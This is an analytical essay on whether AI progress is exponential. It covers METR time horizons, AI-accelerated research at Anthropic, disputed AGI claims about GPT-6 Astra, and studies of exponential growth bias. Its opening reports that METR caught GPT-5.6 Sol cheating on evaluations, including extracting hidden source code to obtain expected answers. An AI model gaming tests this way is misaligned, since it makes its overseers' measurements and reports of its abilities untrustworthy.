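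In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents a new set of measurements that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and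 its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Witkin argues more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the original chart shows almost nothing about real work, because a computer scores every task and METR's human testers are a small and biased sample. The sample matters less to the dispute about growth, since unusually fast or slow testers would mostly shift all the horizons together. The automatic scoring is a more serious problem, because ability at messy work that calls for judgement could grow at a different rate from ability at tasks a computer can score.

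### The same progress on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen steadily for years, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This seems to show a different kind of progress, but he also gives a rule of thumb connecting the index to METR's chart: among the models METR has measured, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon.

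Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, and a model with a score of 150 has an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

| Year | Index | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 165 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 64 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 512 hours |

Each year the index gains the same number of points, while the horizon multiplies by eight. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(ΔI/5), where ΔI is the gain in index points, so a straight line in the index becomes an exponential in hours. But nobody has shown that a 64-hour task is eight times as hard as an 8-hour one. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length, the straight line describes ability better.

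The rule of thumb is also risky outside the range where METR could check it. Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete 30-to-40-hour tasks, well above the point at which METR's January suite stopped giving reliable results.

Percentage scores have a different problem, because they cannot rise above 100. Suppose each problem in a test takes people eight hours, and a model's horizon doubles every four months. With β at 1 in METR's curve, the model scores 6 percent when its horizon is half an hour, 50 percent 16 months later and 94 percent 16 months after that. Its horizon doubles at the same rate, yet the score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of an advanced mathematics benchmark, has saturated in this way, so further scores on it can't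 show whether mathematical ability is still growing.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers cannot simply join scores from an old test to scores from a new one, because the two tests measure different things. The starting score on a new test also depends on how hard its designers made it. On *GDPx*, a benchmark by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) that covers fields such as chip design, law and materials science, the best model scored 12 percent in November 2026. That low score doesn't show that progress is slow, just as a full score on FrontierMath doesn't show that progress has ended.

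### Research tasks inside AI companies

Some AI companies now publish results from their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 23 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

METR's curve allows a rough comparison of these figures with time horizons. If β is 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success (successes per failure). On the two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds rose about 2.9-fold in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. That would mean the horizon doubled about every four and a half months, close to METR's trend since 2023. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to give agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved.

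Naam sees much less dramatic progress in OpenAI's data when he looks at the tasks agents can complete 80 percent of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he estimates task lengths of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and, from similar data, about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer. METR's testers lack background knowledge, and an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

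Both findings can be right, because agents can improve quickly at long tasks while still failing at one short task in five. Researchers who want help with hard problems will notice the improvement, but those who hope to stop checking the agents' work will not. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

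METR has also compared agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR very roughly estimates that each 1 percent gain cost $2,500 in human labour, which means $10,000 would buy about 4 percent. With budgets of up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. Two older models made no real progress, so the agents were getting better, but people were still a better use of a large budget for this task.

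### Has AI sped up AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company did not believe its models had reached that threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In September, the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For that card, METR (2026) had tested the model on five tasks over ten working days.

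From mid-August to late October, METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reached a stronger conclusion. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR finds that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

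If a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length, a line that becomes twice as steep means task length is growing faster than the old exponential. The evidence for this acceleration comes partly from three internal models that are better than anything the public has seen. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

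Rodriguez reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If the causes add together, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and twice as fast with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Naam points to other possible causes. Part of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that its result may hold only for well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

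Staff estimates are much higher. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR drew this figure from informal polls and interviews. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge their own speed-up.

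Even accurate estimates of personal productivity would not measure the pace of research. When code becomes easier to write, people write more of it, including code they would not have bothered with before. In a discussion of work on this question by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one participant describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Any comparison of developers' output with the software they release has the same problem, since someone still has to decide what is worth releasing.

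Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR's report is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it covers one company and about one year. At this stage, the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

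### Revenue and use

Revenue is easier to measure than capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of this apparent faster-than-exponential growth comes from combining OpenAI, which has grown three- to fourfold a year, with Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year.

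Suppose one company earns 10 and triples its earnings every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined earnings go from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270. The total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Growth can keep speeding up this way only until the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the total, and only if that company keeps growing tenfold a year.

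Existing users can increase their use of AI much faster than new users adopt it. The share of US firms that use AI cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Spending by existing users has no such limit. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the median to about $780,000 a day, so a single month's growth is a poor guide to the trend. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also points out that heavier use does not establish that science is moving faster.

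### Which quantities compound

The exponential view fits best where a computer can check the answer and occasional failure is acceptable. The steady-state view has more support where people need reliable results or good judgement, although the data series there are shorter.

| Quantity | Shape so far | Main limit on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent horizon, up to about 16 hours | Compounds | Mostly software tasks, and the rate depends on the starting year |
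| Revenue of frontier AI companies | Compounds | The changing mix of companies raises the total's growth rate |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises steadily in points | Equal gains in points may mean compounding task lengths |
| Anthropic's internal index | Rises about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | One company and about one year |
| OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real tasks | Rises slowly | A few months of data, with Naam's adjustments |
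| Horizons above 16 hours on METR's January suite | Cannot be read | Too few long tasks, and cheating |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Can no longer be read | Scores have reached the top of the scale |
| AI's share of the research speed-up | Cannot be read from outside | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

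## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions of AGI

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chip company Nvidia both said, in different ways, that AGI had arrived, with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in mind. Trying to classify one model cannot establish which definition of AGI is best, but it can reveal definitions that don't settle whether a real system qualifies.

### What Altman, Brockman and Huang said

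In a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance.

OpenAI launched Astra two days later. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

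Some headlines attributed Brockman's claim to OpenAI, including Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The mistake is understandable because he was speaking as president at the company's launch. But Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) has a firmer headline, but it also quotes him leaving it "up to the reader to decide".

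Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but thought that the previous model, Astra or the next model might be the one to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He did not qualify the claim or define the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. It adds that OpenAI's official account had not used the term in its launch posts. Also on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

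Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as at least Huang's third such announcement. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI, but he was answering the unusual question of whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg credits this test to Huang, but Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Fridman had proposed it.

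### Learning new skills

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve. A system gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

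| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning helped Astra a great deal in the Standard harness, although, oddly, it did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning hardly mattered. Astra's lowest score with the adapter is far above its best score in the Standard harness, which suggests that its main difficulty was retaining what it had worked out.

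The Standard harness is better for comparing models. In that harness, OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent, so Astra was a large advance. The Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark in the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short.

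ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. People were still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game.

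Press accounts also caused some confusion. Live Science calls the Provider Adapter proprietary and says rivals cannot use it. OpenAI designed the memory features the adapter uses, but ARC Prize ran the tests itself and describes both harnesses in its public code. A draft of the results OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent instead of 99.9, which Live Science lists among signs that the figures are unreliable. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's results, at different levels of effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one.

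ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also designs its benchmarks to find the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so a perfect score means only that one test no longer reveals a gap, and the next test still might. Because the definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, no single test could confirm a claim to AGI, though one clear failure could refute it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

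### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at *most* economically valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases this as *all* such work, which would be a much stricter standard. Testing GPT-6 Astra against the charter's definition would require a representative sample of paid work, human results on the same tasks, and evidence that the model can work without supervision.

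OpenAI's results for Astra cover parts of this. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, in which agents carry out business processes across several programs, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Neither score can settle the question without human results for comparison. Astra would be far behind office workers who completed 90 percent of the AutomationBench tasks, but ahead of workers who completed 30 percent.

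Some independent evidence is less favorable to Astra. Live Science reports that it ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The ranking does not show how either model compares with a professional, but it counts against the view that Astra crossed a threshold that Sol had not. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch results did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

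As for autonomy, OpenAI estimated that its agents still could not finish most of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Nobody has yet shown that Astra meets the charter's definition, and the results on business processes and research tasks make it unlikely that it does.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition itself. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition leaves out care and ethical judgement. In her view, better benchmark results would not settle the matter, because people could still dispute what to measure.

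The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real (after-inflation) rates. If investors believed forecasts of 10 percent growth, real rates would be near 10 percent. Roytburg reports that they have risen by three or four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of that rise to spending on data centres, but Astra added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

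Interest rates are useful but indirect evidence. They cannot show whether investors doubt that Astra is very capable, or think it is but expect companies to adopt it slowly.

### Mental abilities and levels of performance

Shortly before Astra's release, GPT-5 was still the latest model for which Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests on-the-spot reasoning, one of the ten abilities they score. Full marks for that ability would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

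Long-term memory storage, GPT-5's largest gap, matters more. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman was asked whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning or only one that writes things down. He called the choice of mechanism a detail, and said that notes on a scratchpad had taken models further than seemed reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call a scratchpad a workaround that hides a missing ability. So two testers could agree on everything Astra can do and still give it very different marks for memory.

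Astra is hard to place on the "Levels of AGI" scale, which compares systems with skilled adults. Its score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 clearly puts it above the median skilled adult in some kinds of mathematics. But the ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from the general public, and most of Astra's other published scores are percentages of tasks completed, which cannot be converted into percentiles of skilled adults.

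Forrester, a consultancy, gives its verdict in the title of *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It complains that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and singles out Gary Marcus, who accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to develop the definition based on ten abilities, but in this dispute he used a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

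Forrester has a point about the screenplay, since hardly any well-educated adult could write it, though people find it much easier to laugh at the right moments. Marcus and Brundage regard eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail at the screenplay and still pass. Halperin thinks that by this sort of standard AI has "absolutely" not reached AGI. He cited GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of his supervision to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify. His complaint is fair, but he was describing a different model from Astra.

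### The AGI Society's comparison

The broadest attempt to check the claims is the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September. The society finds that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. (It attributes Brockman's "For me personally" remark to the Stratechery interview, but Android Authority places it at the press briefing.) The society then compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950.

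Many of these tests come from a survey presented at the field's own conference in 2020. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and in the employment test, a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. The society adds more recent benchmarks, "Levels of AGI", the Marcus–Brundage list, and work on robots, automated science and self-driving cars.

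Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The society considers such results evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence, but notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on other components. It concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

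The society's most useful point is its warning against crediting one system with what several systems can do together. It gives this warning because of a proof that OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims. The proof is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Yet for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's own table gives Astra's result as "Prior GPT evidence", which seems to credit Astra with what earlier models did.

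The AGI Society is not neutral, because it is associated with a conference and a journal devoted to AGI. It has reason to want the term to stay meaningful, and perhaps to resist companies that declare the field's goal achieved. Its tests involving kitchens and cars also make Astra look less general than a list of desk work would, and "Levels of AGI" deliberately leaves out physical tasks. But the society links to its sources, so readers can check its comparisons.

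### The verdicts side by side

The first row below uses Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which puts breadth first.

| Definition | Evidence it needs | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Ability to handle a wide range of topics and tasks | Strong results from mathematics to computer use | AGI, as chatbots already were in 2023 |
| Skill acquisition | Human-like efficiency at learning any human skill | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in abstract games only | Not shown |
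| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench, without a human comparison | Not shown, and unlikely |
| Ten mental abilities | A score for each ability | Partial evidence on reasoning, and a dispute over whether notes count as memory | Open |
| "Competent" on the "Levels of AGI" scheme | Median skilled adult or better on most cognitive tasks | Few results that allow the comparison | Open |
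| Marcus–Brundage list | Eight of ten tasks | No direct results in the launch scores | Not shown |
| Fridman's business test | A $1 billion company built by AI | A hypothetical, according to an analyst Roytburg interviewed | Not met so far |

Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under the least demanding definition. Several of the others could in principle classify it, but the benchmarks that companies publish at a launch were not designed to supply the evidence. Better testing could fill many of these gaps, but it could not settle whether a scratchpad counts as memory or whether the Standard harness is the right one for judging AGI.

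### Wang's claim about superintelligence

After the US midterm elections in November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", a claim about the tier after AGI. Common Dreams describes this as an implicit reaction to news from Anthropic, where the mathematician Levent Alpöge had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when Wang wrote.

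Even a correct proof would support only part of Wang's claim. It would be an extraordinary result in one field, achieved by an expert working with an AI system, whereas Bostrom's definition covers nearly every field. Wang's statement was mostly a forecast. He expected AI to soon outperform the best humans in nearly all fields, and thought upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves.

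METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is more relevant to that forecast, because it concerns the mechanism Wang has in mind. It does not show whether the acceleration will last.

Wang's critics disagreed with one another about what was wrong with his post. The statistician Will Fithian accepted its general argument but noticed that Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thought the danger came from the people who control the technology.

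## What experiments show about extrapolation, labels and dates

Alexandr Wang's post about superintelligence combined a label, a near date and an expectation of rapid growth, and his critics may have been reacting to any of the three. Experimenters can separate the effects of these by randomly assigning people to see different wordings, or different views of the same trend, and comparing their answers. Such experiments can show what changes people's answers, but not whether the answers are right or whether the change lasts once people hear the other side.

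### How people extend an exponential series

Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) is the starting point for research on exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate quantities that grow exponentially. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a few years of data and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct value. A series of this kind might run 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each year's value about 2.7 times the one before. Five years later it reaches 22,026, but someone who keeps adding the last increase, 93, would predict only 613.

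Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe these answers with a simple formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would make no error. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. α varied from person to person. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person would extend the series above to about 400, even less than if they added 93 a year.

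Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that more data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. How the data is displayed matters more. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. A logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, turns an exponential curve into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, 122 participants each looked at 20 figures. Their predictions were close to the target on logarithmic scales and fell furthest short on ordinary scales, especially when the epidemic was already well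 advanced.

Timmers and Wagenaar tried inverting the series. Instead of the number of crimes per day, for example, one can report the average time between two crimes, which shrinks as crime grows. They gave 21 falling series to 35 students at Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students who predicted a value answered correctly. Other students predicted when the series would reach a stated level, and they did better still. The right answer was always 1980, and even a student three-quarters of the way down the ranking typically answered 1980 or 1982.

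The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls over time. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, it would run 100, 33, 11, 4, 1. The same progress expressed as rising efficiency would run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. If Timmers and Wagenaar's result carries over, people should find the falling series easier to extend, because the numbers they can see already show most of the change.

### Borrowing and saving

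Household finance gives some evidence that the bias also affects people outside the laboratory. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year. The interest is $200, which looks like a rate of 20 percent. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and has the full $1,000 only at the start. Savers can make a similar mistake. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $15,000 in 40 years, but a person who ignores interest on the interest expects $3,800.

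Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, argue that a single bias explains both mistakes. After allowing for many other differences between households, they found that more biased households borrow more, save less, prefer shorter-term loans and investments, use financial advice more and benefit more from it. This is an association, since nobody can assign the bias to households at random. People who dislike thinking about money might both do worse on the questions and save less.

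Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured the bias in a sample representative of the US population and paid people for accurate answers. They classified about a third of the sample as fully biased, meaning that these people ignored compounding altogether. More biased people had fewer assets, as in Stango and Zinman's data. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias, so showing a lawmaker a chart of AI progress may be less effective than hoped.

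### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

In March 2020, correcting people's misperceptions of exponential growth did seem to work, and it also affected what they wanted governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run while US cases were doubling about every three days.

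The researchers first measured the bias by asking participants to guess the number of US cases on each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the average guesses formed an almost straight line, while the actual case numbers followed a curve. Conservatives made this error more strongly than liberals.

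The same pattern may appear in memories of AI. A person who assumes steady progress could remember the chatbots of 2023 as more capable than they were and underrate what the newest agents can do. Researchers could easily test this by asking people to estimate past measurements, such as the length of task that GPT-4 could complete.

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases kept doubling every three days, and told the other half neither. The instruction made people's estimates of recent cases curve upward more, though they were still too low, and it raised support for social distancing (p = 0.019). A p-value that low makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure how much support rose.

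The instruction gave people new information as well as correcting their reasoning. Someone who learned for the first time that cases were doubling every three days had good reason to become more worried, even without any bias. The third study dealt with this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone then estimated the number 15 days ahead, but half the participants first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, which took them through the doublings one at a time (2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the starting number). This group's final estimates were 173 percent higher than the other group's, and its support for distancing and a lockdown was also higher (p = 0.024).

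This is the best evidence that helping people estimate compound growth can change their views on policy. Lammers and colleagues also report a statistical analysis in which the higher estimates account for the greater support. That analysis is less conclusive than the experiment because they randomly assigned people to a method of estimating, not to a particular estimate. The intermediate guesses may also have increased support by making people spend longer imagining the epidemic.

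A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, similarly reports that short educational prompts reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions. But Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias mostly failed. They suggest that people were more willing to learn in 2020 because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. Earlier research found that people who lived through Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s were also more open to correction. Most people have no comparable experience of AI, since they can't watch a model's time horizon double as they watched prices or infections double.

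### Doubling times, growth rates and deadlines

In the same month, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested whether different descriptions of the same epidemic would help. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In the scenario, a country has 974 cases. Without countermeasures, cases grow by 26 percent a day, doubling every three days. With countermeasures, they grow by 9 percent a day, doubling every eight days.

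Each student saw one of four versions. Half saw growth rates and half saw doubling times. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated the time until the country reached a million cases. They also estimated what the measures would achieve, either in cases avoided or in days gained. The correct answers are in brackets.

| Version | Median forecast without measures | Underestimated growth | Median benefit of measures | Underestimated benefit |
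|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, cases | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 8,600 cases (986,330) | 94% |
| Doubling time, cases | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% | 82,000 cases (984,271) | 87% |
| Growth rate, days | 30 days (30) | 42% | 60 days (50) | 44% |
| Doubling time, days | 30 days (30) | 21% | 50 days (50) | 36% |

Doubling times make the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply 974 cases by 1,024 to give 997,376. A student given the growth rate has to work out 1.26 to the power of 30 without a calculator. Even with doubling times, the median forecast of cases was too low by a factor of almost four.

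Asking for a length of time helped more, and the median student got the 30-day forecast exactly right with both ways of stating growth. Schonger and Sele compare the versions by the share of biased students, but this measure counts errors in only one direction, so a student who thought the country would reach a million cases in five days would not count as biased. The shares in the last two rows are therefore a poor measure of individual students' accuracy, though the medians are reassuring.

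A slowdown in AI can be described in the same four ways. Suppose a model's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and a government could slow this to every eight months. The policy would cut annual growth from 700 percent to 183 percent. After two years, the horizon would be 128 hours instead of 1,024, so the policy would "avoid" 896 hours. Equivalently, the horizon would reach 1,024 hours, about half a working year, after four years instead of two. Two extra years are much easier to weigh against the drawbacks of a slowdown than a drop of 517 percentage points in growth.

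These versions are equally accurate but may affect an audience differently. When the question used growth rates and cases, the median student in Schonger and Sele's experiment gave an estimate of the cases avoided that was less than 1% of the true number. A campaigner for slower AI development would do well to talk about time gained, and an opponent might prefer growth rates. However, Schonger and Sele measured only understanding, not support for the countermeasures.

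Students who knew that people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves, so a warning about the bias is unlikely to be enough. But the students relied on intuition, and a parliamentary committee can ask someone to calculate the growth in a spreadsheet. The bias probably matters most when people form a quick opinion before anyone does the calculation.

### What carries over to AI

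All these experiments score answers against an exponential curve. That is fair when the experimenter invented the series or stipulated that growth continues, but less fair for judging real forecasts. The United States had about 200,000 coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the whole population would have caught the virus by early May. Whatever their reasons, people who refused to extend the curve that far were right.

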